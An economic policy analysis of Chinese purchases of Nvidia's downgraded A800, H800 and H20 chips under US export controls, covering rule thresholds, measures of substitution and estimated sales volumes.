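# Chinese purchases of A800, H800 and H20 chips as evidence of substitution under export limits

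## The chips, the rules and the question

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for these chips, responded by making weaker versions that it could still sell there. It sold the A800 and H800 under the first rule, then the H20 after the government tightened the rule a year later. Chinese companies bought all three, spending billions of dollars. Their purchases are evidence of how buyers respond when a government blocks sales of the best computing hardware but still allows sales of the next best.

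The Chinese case matters beyond trade policy because it is perhaps the closest thing to a trial of a global cap on AI chips, which would limit total output or the performance of each chip for every buyer in the world. No government has tried such a cap. The trial is imperfect because the United States imposed an export limit, which bars or requires licenses for sales of certain chips to certain countries but leaves production and sales elsewhere free.

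### Accelerators and their buyers

An AI accelerator is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, which thousands of small units can do in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) began as hardware for video games. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that GPUs suit AI much better than ordinary processors because the work can be done in parallel. All the Nvidia chips in this case are GPUs for data centres.

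Companies use accelerators for training and inference. In training, the chips process a huge amount of data and adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. Training and inference strain different parts of the hardware.

A chip's processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second. Its memory bandwidth is the speed at which it moves data to and from its own memory. Memory bandwidth often matters more for inference, as a rough calculation shows. To produce one token (a word or a piece of a word), a chip running a language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, must read all 70 gigabytes from memory and do about 140 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, enough for about 48 tokens. Its processing units could do the operations for about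 14,000 tokens in the same time. Operators narrow this gap by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, but memory usually remains the bottleneck.

Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data, matters most in training, where thousands of chips may work on one model and must keep combining their results. If the links are slow, the processing units sit idle. Once the links are fast enough, processing performance limits training instead. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, treats processing performance as the typical limit on training and memory bandwidth as the usual limit on inference.

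The main buyers in China are large internet and cloud companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, along with smaller AI laboratories. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, offered a domestic alternative, its Ascend chips. In November 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis placed Huawei's Ascend 910B between Nvidia's A100 and H100 in performance and reported that several Chinese operators of very large data centres were buying it (Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*). But domestic supply was limited. Khan and colleagues estimate that China's output of advanced AI chips would reach only 1 to 4% of American production in 2025.

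With domestic supply this small, one foreign company's sales can serve as evidence of the whole country's demand. It also helps that the A800 and H800 were made for one market. Lenovo, which sold servers with these chips, listed the A800 for customers in China, Hong Kong and Macau, and did not offer the A100 there (Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*). Someone who bought an A800 in Shanghai in 2023 would very likely have bought an A100 or H100 otherwise. The choice of chips changed because the US government restricted exports for military reasons, rather than because Chinese companies wanted something different.

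Nvidia chose which features to remove, and it had a strong incentive to remove those its customers would miss least. The sales are therefore harder to interpret as evidence of substitution, because they reflect Nvidia's skill at designing around the rules as well as buyers' willingness to accept weaker chips.

### What each rule limited

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was the first rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It required a licence for China if a chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and also scored 4,800 or more on processing. The score is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, so a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations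 per second. The bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement worked as a ban.

These chip controls took effect on 21 October 2022. The A100 and H100 were already off the Chinese market, because the US government had told Nvidia by letter in late August to seek licences for both.

The A100 exceeded both limits, the second narrowly. Nvidia's datasheet lists 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and links of 600 GB/s. Since the rule caught only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by lowering either figure. It kept the processing speed and slowed the links to 400 GB/s, the only difference that Lenovo Press records between the A100 and the A800. Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version of the A800 also lists 400 GB/s. The rule counted every connection except those to memory, so the chip's 64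 GB/s connection to its host computer brings the total to 464 GB/s, still well under the limit. Capping the speed in software would not have been enough, because the rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s.

AskGeek's *NVIDIA A800 PCIe 80 GB videocard review* dates the A800's release to 8 November 2022, 18 days after the controls took effect. The H800, a version of the newer H100, followed on 21 March 2023, according to Technical City's *H800 SXM5*. Its links also ran at 400 GB/s, against 900 for the full H100. Nvidia cut its performance on 64-bit arithmetic too. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs* gives 0.8 trillion operations per second, while the equivalent H100 card has 26 trillion. Scientific simulation needs 64-bit arithmetic, but AI hardly uses it, and the H800 kept all of the H100's performance at 8 and 16 bits.

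A year later the bureau set out to close the gap. Its stated aim, as Export Compliance Daily quoted it, was to catch chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The new rule dropped the interconnect test, which was, as the Georgetown research centre CSET points out, the very parameter around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips. Processing performance now sufficed on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) named the old score "total processing performance", or TPP, and wrote it as a formula:

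TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts one multiplication plus one addition as two operations. The bureau also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's processing silicon. The law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that without a density test, a buyer could combine many small, legal chips into the equivalent of a restricted one.

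For data-centre chips the rule drew these lines:

- a stricter tier for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92;
- a lower tier for chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and for those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips in the lower tier could qualify for an exception that involved notifying the government in advance. The A800, at 4,992, and the H800 both fell in the stricter tier. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, but the government told Nvidia on 23 October that the requirement applied to its data-centre chips immediately. Lenovo Press' guide to the A800, updated on 26 October, lists the product as withdrawn.

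The H20 shows how closely a designer can keep to such limits. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which multiplied by 8 gives a TPP of 2,368. At 16 bits the chip does 148 trillion operations per second, which gives the same TPP. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, whose die measures 814 square millimetres according to a Wikipedia table. If the H20 uses that die, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91.

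The H20's TPP of 2,368 is less than half the 4,800 threshold. Its density is below both the 5.92 threshold and the 3.2 threshold that applies to chips with a TPP above 1,600. The rule also covers chips within a lower density band if their TPP is at least 2,400. The H20's density is within that band, but its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, too low, so four trillion more 8-bit operations per second would have brought the chip under the controls.

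To stay below the density test's limit of 3.2 with a TPP of 2,368, a chip needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia could therefore pass the test by taking one of the largest dies in production and leaving most of its processing power unused. The full H100 has the same area and a density of about 19.

Neither threshold limited memory bandwidth, and the bureau had just stopped limiting interconnect speed. Nvidia gave the H20 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has, and restored the interconnect to the H100's full 900 GB/s. Although the H20 has 15% of the H100's processing performance, Patel and colleagues judged it over 20% faster than the H100 at inference with large language models.

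The next restriction targeted those strengths. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Khan and colleagues note that by December officials had approved exports in only limited quantities.

Policy changed on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule gives Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, as an example. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, so Nvidia did not need to redesign it. Nvidia had designed chips to fit the government's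 limits in 2022 and 2023, but this time the government set limits that chips already on sale could meet.

To use this permission, exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Read literally, this limit excludes any chip made only for China, because a chip with no American shipments would have a limit of zero.

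Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, before the change, the best controlled chip outperformed the best uncontrolled one by a factor of 23.6. They calculate that the change could reduce this factor to 3.54. That would be a 6.7-fold reduction, which matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's.

For the six chips in the table, the A100, H100 and H200 figures come from Nvidia's datasheets for the versions used in large training servers. For recent chips, Nvidia advertises 8-bit performance with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the number. The rules exclude this doubling, so the H100's 3,958 trillion operations become 1,979 before the multiplication by 8. Lenovo documented the H800 only as a plug-in card, with a TPP of 12,104, the same as the H100 card. For the server version of the H800, the table uses the H100's processing and memory figures because the two chips differed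 only in their links and 64-bit arithmetic. An official H20 datasheet is hard to find, so the table uses figures from the press. A would-be buyer who asked for a datasheet on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, was told to try the sales team.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
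| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | Without a licence until August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 | Licence only since August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 400 | March to October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | From 2024 to April 2025; licence only since then |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 900 | Licence only; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

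### The question

The A800, H800 and H20 are downgraded chips, which are versions of a leading chip with some performance removed so that the maker could legally sell them to Chinese buyers. For most of the time between late 2022 and April 2025, one of them was the best permitted chip, meaning the most capable one a Chinese buyer could legally purchase. The question is how much demand moved to that chip when the rules barred better ones, how fast it moved, and how much computing capacity buyers then got for their money.

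The downgrades differ enough to test substitution at two levels of severity. The A800 had a third less interconnect bandwidth than the A100 but was otherwise the same. The H20 had 15% of the H100's processing performance and 119% of its memory bandwidth. It was therefore a much worse chip for training large models but only slightly worse for running finished ones, and a company that wanted it for running models could sensibly have kept spending as before. High H20 sales are compatible with either a large loss of capacity or almost none, depending on what the buyers wanted the chips for.

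The speed of substitution also needs careful interpretation, because buyers cannot switch to a chip that does not yet exist. The A800 was on sale within weeks. Patel and colleagues expected mass production of the H20 to begin before the end of 2023, but TweakTown later gave the date as the second quarter of 2024, about half a year after it became illegal to sell the H800. Low purchases during those months may reflect Nvidia's production schedule more than customers' reluctance to buy.

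## Choosing a measure of substitution

A Chinese company that could no longer buy H100s might have spent the same money on H20s, spent less, bought Huawei chips or waited. "Substitution" could mean the share of the money that moved to the H20, the share of its planned computing capacity that the company still obtained, or how sensitive its choice was to the two chips' prices. These measures produce very different results for the H20.

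To illustrate the differences, suppose a company plans to buy 1,000 H100s at $25,000 each, for $25 million. After the ban, it buys 1,500 H20s at $12,000 each, for $18 million. It spends another $3 million on Huawei chips and leaves $4 million unspent.

### Four candidate measures

Spending retention compares the money that went to the downgraded chip with the money that would have gone to the barred one:

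spending retention = spending on the downgraded chip ÷ spending on the barred chip had there been no limit

For the invented company this is 18 ÷ 25, or 72%. For China as a whole, the numerator is Nvidia's revenue from the downgraded chip, and the denominator is an estimate of what Chinese buyers would have spent without the rules, which nobody can observe.

Capacity retention makes the same comparison in computing capacity:

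capacity retention = capacity obtained through the downgraded chip ÷ capacity that buyers would have obtained without the limit

Capacity retention requires the same inputs as spending retention, plus both chips' prices and a unit of capacity. If the unit is 8-bit operations per second, an H20 has 0.15 times the capacity of an H100. The company's 1,500 H20s then have the capacity of 225 H100s, and its capacity retention is 22.5%.

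The diversion ratio comes from competition policy, where authorities use it to judge how closely two merging firms' products compete:

diversion ratio from A to B = increase in purchases of B ÷ decrease in purchases of A

*Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines the diversion ratio as the fraction of consumers leaving one product who switch to a particular substitute. Measured by spending, the invented company diverts 72% of the money it would have spent on H100s to the H20, 12% to Huawei and 16% to the outside option, which here means buying no chip. If the total budget is fixed, the diversion ratios to all alternatives and the outside option add up to 100%. An analyst who uses them therefore needs sales figures for every alternative to find out where the rest of the money went.

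The revenue diversion ratio, which counts money instead of chips, is the better measure here. Conlon and Mortimer's framework assumes that each consumer buys one item, as most car buyers do, but companies buy accelerators by the thousand and can replace one strong chip with several weak ones. If a company bought 1,500 H20s in place of 1,000 H100s, counting chips would give the strange result of a 150% diversion ratio. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024) lists several ways to estimate the revenue ratio: firms' internal documents, consumer surveys, data on household spending, and events in which a product enters or leaves the market. China has had several such events, as the rules removed the A100 and H100 in 2022, the A800 and H800 in 2023, and the H20 in 2025.

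If a ban stops every planned purchase of the barred chip, the revenue diversion ratio to the downgraded chip equals spending retention. Smuggling makes the two measures differ. If the company still obtained $5 million worth of H100s illegally, it would have lost only $20 million of purchases. Its $18 million of H20s would then give a diversion ratio of 90%, while its spending retention would still be 72%.

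The elasticity of substitution describes how buyers respond to relative prices:

elasticity of substitution = −(percentage change in the ratio of H20s to H100s bought) ÷ (percentage change in the ratio of the H20's price to the H100's)

If the H20 became 10% cheaper relative to the H100 and buyers raised the ratio of H20s to H100s by 20%, the elasticity of substitution would be 2. This elasticity is the most ambitious of the four measures, because an economist could use it to predict the effect of an untried tax or subsidy. Estimating it requires a market where the same buyers could choose either chip at several relative prices, and where those prices changed for some reason other than demand.

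### What a ban reveals about buyers

A chip ban removes a product from a whole country's market, roughly as Conlon and Mortimer removed products from vending machines in a separate experiment. They took out six top-selling products, singly or in pairs, and recorded what customers bought instead. They found significant diversion to the remaining products. Because they chose which products to remove and when, they could attribute the changes in sales to the removals.

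The chip rules are a much less tidy experiment because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 in response to them, whereas the vending machines already held the alternatives. Demand was also rising steeply. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's worldwide revenue from AI computing rose about ninefold, from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. With demand growing that fast, a Chinese company could have spent more on H20s than it had ever spent on A100s and still have spent far less than it would have without the rules.

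A ban also affects different buyers than a price rise does. Conlon and Mortimer show that, in their model, each consumer has a single diversion ratio, which depends only on how that consumer ranks the alternatives. The ratio is the same whether the product became more expensive, became worse or disappeared, but these changes make different consumers choose again. A small price rise drives away only the most price-sensitive buyers, while removing the product forces all its buyers to choose again.

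In data on car sales, Conlon and Mortimer found that estimates based on removing a model put the share of buyers who would give up on buying a car about 30% lower than estimates based on a small price rise did. Something similar may be true of chips, in which case Chinese purchases after a ban would overstate how many buyers would stay in the market under a policy that raised chip prices.

### Why the sales give no elasticity

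Chinese buyers never had a legal choice between the H100 and the H20, because Nvidia made the H20 for China after the ban had ended legal sales of the H100 there. Buyers elsewhere could still get the H100. In legal Chinese sales, the ratio of H20s to H100s was zero before the ban and undefined after it. Because the two chips never had legal prices in China at the same time, the sales reflect a forced choice and not a response to relative prices.

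One might try to get round this by treating the ban as an extreme price rise. Conlon and Mortimer do treat removing a product as equivalent to raising its price until nobody buys it. That works for diversion, but it does not help with the elasticity, as the standard model with a constant elasticity shows. If a buyer has a fixed budget for the two chips, the share that goes to the H20 is

H20 share = a × p^(1−σ) ÷ [a × p^(1−σ) + b × P^(1−σ)]

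Here p is the price of the H20, P is the price of the H100, σ is the elasticity, and a and b are constants for how much the buyer likes each chip. If σ is above 1, the term containing P shrinks to zero as P rises without limit, and the H20's share goes to 100%, whether σ is 2 or 20. A company's decision to move its whole chip budget to the H20 would therefore show only that its elasticity was above 1. If the budget can also shrink, spending retention adds one observation, but the model also needs another unknown, how readily the company gives up chips for other things.

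Diversion is also easier to estimate than elasticity in other markets. Conlon and Mortimer give the example of Britain's competition authority, which asks shoppers where they would go if their usual store closed. The authority can estimate an average diversion ratio from the answers, but not how shoppers respond to prices.

Black-market prices could fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui were selling H100s, H200s and the newer B200s. Lawyers told the newspaper that people in China may legally receive and resell such chips if they pay the import tariffs, although whoever sends them there violates American rules.

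A black-market price puts a lower bound on what a better chip is worth to the buyer. Suppose a company pays $40,000 for a smuggled H100 when it could buy H20s for $12,000 each. It could have bought 3.3 H20s for the same money, so an H100 must be worth at least that many to it. An H100 has 6.7 times the processing performance of an H20 but only 0.84 times the memory bandwidth, which suggests that the company was not buying for memory bandwidth alone.

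An analyst cannot estimate the elasticity from such prices, however. They include compensation for the smuggler's legal risk, and the chips may come without a warranty or support. Some large companies may refuse to buy smuggled chips at any price, so the quotes reflect the demand of those willing to take the risk. Nobody publishes the quantities sold. The prices also rise with demand, so an analyst cannot tell whether buyers are responding to the price or causing it. Unofficial quotes are also noisy. Epoch AI cites "street" prices for the H800 from $35,000 to $69,000, and considers the top of that range almost certainly unrepresentative.

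For these reasons, spending retention and capacity retention are the practical measures, and diversion ratios are a check on where the rest of the money went.

### From money to capacity

Measuring capacity retention requires a unit that can compare different chips. The most common is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of an H100, excluding the doubling from sparsity. An H20 is about 0.15 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because companies now use it widely for inference and the major laboratories use it for training.

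TPP, the score used in the American rules, gives the same ratio for these two chips. The choice of measure matters more for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which also does 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the Blackwell B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of an H100 or H200. At 8 bits, it does 4,500 trillion operations per second according to Khan and colleagues, which is only 2.3 times as many as an H100 or H200.

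Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it relies on published specifications. Real workloads run below the peak performance listed there. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite tests in which H100s reached 70 to 75% of their theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the published peaks assume a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly.

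The unit also does not measure how fast a chip moves data. An H800 counts as one full H100-equivalent, although its links to other chips run at less than half the speed of the H100's. Blablová and Rahman calculate that Huawei's Ascend 910B matched the H100's processing performance per dollar when both were new, at about $16,000 against the H100's retail price of $44,000. They still consider the 910B less useful for large modern workloads because its memory and its links to other chips are slower.

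With a unit in hand, one can convert money into capacity. Let E₀ be what buyers would have spent on the barred chip and E₁ what they spend on the downgraded one. Let k₀ and k₁ be the prices of one unit of capacity on the two chips. Capacity is money divided by the price per unit, so

capacity retention = (E₁ ÷ k₁) ÷ (E₀ ÷ k₀) = (E₁ ÷ E₀) ÷ (k₁ ÷ k₀)

The first bracket on the right is spending retention, which gives the working formula:

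capacity retention = spending retention ÷ (downgraded chip's price per unit of capacity ÷ barred chip's price per unit of capacity)

The dataset behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* prices an H100 at $25,000 and an H20 at $12,000. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, so one H100-equivalent bought as H20s costs $12,000 ÷ 0.15, or $80,000, which is 3.2 times the price of an H100. If Chinese buyers had spent on H20s all the money they would have spent on H100s, their capacity retention would have been 1 ÷ 3.2, or about 31%. To keep all their capacity, they would have had to spend 3.2 times as much. The invented company's spending retention is 72%, so its capacity retention is 72% ÷ 3.2, or 22.5%, the same as in the direct count.

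The result depends heavily on prices. At the H100's retail price of $44,000, full spending retention would mean capacity retention of 55%. If the H20 cost $15,000, near the top of the reported range, and the H100 cost $25,000, capacity retention would be 25%. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared chips using release prices where they could find them. Their comparison implies that an H200 offers about twice the processing performance per dollar of an H20, which would mean capacity retention of 50%. They left about a third of their GPUs out of the price analysis because Nvidia seldom publishes prices for such chips.

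The formula also assumes that buyers can add up weak chips to get the capacity of strong ones. Khan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that companies link chips into clusters, so performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip. But it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100's processing performance, and they would draw about 3.8 times as much electricity at the maximum power in Epoch AI's dataset (400 watts for an H20 and 700 for an H100). They also need more servers, cables and floor space. For a buyer whose budget has to cover all of this, 31% is probably too high.

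### The same sum with memory bandwidth

Repeating the calculation with memory bandwidth as the unit reverses the answer, making the downgraded chip the cheaper source of capacity. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so each terabyte per second costs $25,000 ÷ 3.35, or about $7,460. An H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, so each costs $3,000.

| Unit of capacity | Price per unit, H100 | Price per unit, H20 | Price ratio | Capacity retention at full spending |
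|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalent | $25,000 | $80,000 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Terabyte per second of memory bandwidth | $7,460 | $3,000 | 0.40 | 249% |

A company that bought for memory bandwidth could have spent 60% less by choosing the H20 over the H100, without losing any bandwidth. The exact saving depends on the chips' prices, but with the H100 at $25,000, the H20 is better value for bandwidth and worse value for compute at any price between $3,750 and about $29,900.

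Patel and colleagues estimated that the H20 is over 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which supports the same conclusion. At that speed, $12,000 spent on an H20 buys as much inference as $30,000 spent on H100s, so capacity retention is again about 250% at full spending.

Economists met a similar problem in the 1980s, when Japan agreed to limit the number of cars it exported to the United States. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, compared these cars with Japanese compact trucks, which faced a 25% tariff rather than a limit on numbers. He found that the quality of the cars improved substantially, but his results for the trucks were ambiguous.

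A binding quota makes cars scarce, and so adds about the same dollar amount to the price of a basic model as to that of a better one. If a $5,000 car and an $8,000 car both go up by $1,000, the better car goes from costing 60% more to costing 50% more, which makes it relatively more attractive. A percentage tariff leaves the ratio unchanged. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (Feenstra 1993) puts the added amount at $434 per car in 1981 and $1,096 in 1984. Prices rose by 49% between 1980 and 1985, and about half of the increase came from added features such as power and equipment, which a count of cars would have missed.

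The car quota limited the number of cars but not their quality, while the 2023 chip rule limited processing performance per chip but not memory bandwidth or the number of chips. In both cases, makers supplied more of what was not limited.

Feenstra's work also gives a reason not to take the 249% at face value. The quota pushed American buyers towards better-equipped cars than they would otherwise have chosen, so they valued the extra features at less than they paid for them. He estimates the resulting loss at between a quarter and a third of the value of the upgrading, or about $500 per car in 1985. Likewise, extra memory bandwidth is worth its price only to a company that can use it.

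### Matching the unit to the use

Whether a company can use the extra bandwidth depends on how many operations its work requires per byte read from memory. At its peak, an H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and an H100 can do 591. Below 74 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is 19% faster. Above 591, processing speed limits both, and the H20 runs at 15% of the H100's speed. Between those points, the H20's advantage shrinks and then disappears. At the prices above, the H20 gives more output per dollar than the H100 up to about 184 operations per byte.

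For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, producing tokens takes 2 operations per byte when the chip serves one user and about 100 when it serves 50 at once. By this simple estimate, the H20 remains the better buy until a chip serves about 90 users at a time. The true number is probably higher, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation.

Training processes thousands of tokens each time the chip reads the parameters, so it performs far more than 591 operations per byte. Only part of inference falls below that ratio. Khan and colleagues divide inference into two stages. Processing performance usually limits the first, when the chip processes the user's request, and memory bandwidth usually limits the second, when it generates the answer. A service that reads long documents and gives short answers would therefore gain less from the H20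 than one that writes long answers.

The unit of capacity must therefore match the use that a government wants to limit. For a limit on training large models, the unit should be operations. By that measure, even if Chinese companies had moved all their H100 spending to the H20, they would have bought roughly two-thirds less capacity. For a limit on running finished models, memory bandwidth is the better unit, and the same purchases could have given them more capacity than the H100s they replaced. Averaging the two results would give 140%, which is not an accurate measure of capacity for either use.

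## Building the sales record from revenue and prices

Calculating spending retention and capacity retention requires sales figures for the downgraded chips, which Nvidia rarely publishes. It reports quarterly revenue for broad lines of business and discusses individual chips only when it chooses to, so outsiders estimate unit sales by dividing revenue by price. The most detailed public estimates are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database covering AI chips sold by the major designers since 2022.

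### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with quarterly compute revenue, which covers processors and servers for data centres but not networking equipment such as switches. It subtracts 1 to 5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share ÷ average price

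It then converts the results from Nvidia's fiscal quarters, which end in late January, April, July and October, to calendar quarters.

Revenue is easiest to split by chip for the models Nvidia sells worldwide, because its executives talk about them. They told investors, for example, that the Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. They said much less about the chips for China, so Epoch AI infers those chips' share from China's share of Nvidia's business. It estimates that the A800 and H800 together made up about 20% of compute revenue through late 2023, when China accounted for 19% of data-centre sales. It estimates the H20's share at about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025, because China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

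Epoch AI takes its prices from press and analyst reports. The Financial Times reported a price of about $10,000 for an A800 in 2023, in line with the $10,000 to $15,000 Epoch AI uses for an A100. Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $35,000 for the H800. Reported H20 prices mostly fell between $12,000 and $15,000 in 2024, and Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 for that year and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025. Its central price is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the low and high prices, or about $12,200 for the H20 in 2024 and $11,400 in 2025.

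Dividing the price of a whole server by its number of chips can overstate the price of each chip. Reuters reported that a server with eight H800s sold for about $280,000, or $35,000 per chip. But SemiAnalysis put the price of a similar H100 server at $270,000 and that of its eight chips at $195,000, or about $24,000 each. Dividing chip revenue by $35,000 instead of $24,000 would undercount the chips by about 30%. Overcounting is also possible, because Nvidia sells some chips inside its own servers, and its compute revenue then includes the servers' other parts. Epoch AI estimates that these parts made up less than 10% of data-centre revenue in 2023, and set its price ranges wide enough to allow for them.

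An error in the assumed price changes the estimated number of chips but not the money spent. If the H20 averaged $13,000 in 2025, Nvidia sold 12% fewer chips than the estimate based on the central price. Price estimates therefore matter more for capacity retention than for spending retention.

### A worked quarter

For the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, nobody needs to estimate the H20's share of revenue. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales, all from before the licence requirement of 9 April. At $11,400 each,

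$4,600,000,000 ÷ $11,400 ≈ 403,500 chips

At $13,000 per chip, Nvidia would have delivered about 354,000 H20s that quarter, and at $10,000, about 460,000. Orders exceeded deliveries, since Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s.

Epoch AI lists 362,365 H20s for January to March 2025, about 10% fewer. The main reason is the calendar. Nvidia's fiscal quarter ran for 91 days from 27 January, and only 64 of those days fell before the end of March. The first 26 days of January belong to the previous fiscal quarter, when Nvidia was selling fewer H20s per day. Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter, so its figure combines parts of two quarters:

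- 64 ÷ 91 of the 403,500 chips, or about 284,000;
- 26 days at the average rate for October to December 2024 (325,386 chips in 92 days), or about 92,000.

The total is about 376,000, within 4% of Epoch AI's figure. The remaining gap probably comes from the deduction for software and cloud services, and from using a rounded 13% share where Nvidia's exact H20 revenue was available.

The constant rate is a poor assumption for this quarter, because legal sales to China stopped partway through it. If Nvidia delivered all 403,500 chips in the 73 days to 9 April, about 354,000 of them fall in January to March. The total for those three months would then be about 446,000, or 23% above Epoch AI's figure, and the total for April to June would be lower by the same number of chips. The fiscal quarter is therefore a better basis for measuring how fast buyers reacted to the threat of a ban.

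### Total sales

Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates gives the totals below. The spending column multiplies the chips by the central price for each year.

| Chip | Chips sold | 90% range | Spending | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 121,000 | 93,000 to 158,000 | $1.5 billion | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 94,000 to 144,000 | $3.4 billion | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 1.18 to 1.89 million | $17.8 billion | 224,000 |

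Buyers spent about 3.6 times as much on the H20 as on the A800 and H800 together, and received about 1.4 times as much processing capacity.

The ranges in the table are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly ranges. Adding them assumes that the errors run in the same direction every quarter. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range for the H20 would shrink to about 1.36 to 1.67 million. The errors are probably partly correlated, because a wrong price would affect every quarter of a year, while a wrong guess about one quarter's mix of chips might not carry over to the next.

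The H20 total also includes chips that did not go to China. Epoch AI lists 17,168 H20s for July to September 2025. Its method assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter, and these chips represent the 27 days of July in Nvidia's quarter from 28 April to 27 July. That implies about 58,000 for the whole quarter. Nvidia could not legally have sold these chips to China, because it received licences only in August, but it did sell some H20s elsewhere in mid-2025. Removing the 58,000 lowers the total by 4%, to about 1.44 million.

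All these figures come from a run of Epoch AI's model on 28 January 2026. Epoch AI continues to revise the database, and its *AI chips* page lists an update on 24 November 2026.

### Checks against other estimates

The best test of the method is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI's revenue split implies an average closer to $30,000. These errors are fairly small, but Nvidia discloses more about these chips than about any others. Because Huang excluded China, his figures can't be used to check the estimates for the A800, H800 or H20.

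Where a company discloses less, the errors can be much larger. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an earlier account of Epoch AI's methods, estimated that Amazon had 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips, with a best guess of 2.5 million. Amazon then disclosed that it had about 1.4 million. The estimate was based on data-centre sizes and analysts' reports, without revenue figures like those Nvidia publishes. Epoch AI says it is most confident in its Nvidia estimates. The H20 falls between these cases because Nvidia's total compute revenue is public, but the H20's share of it is known directly for only one quarter of the main sales period.

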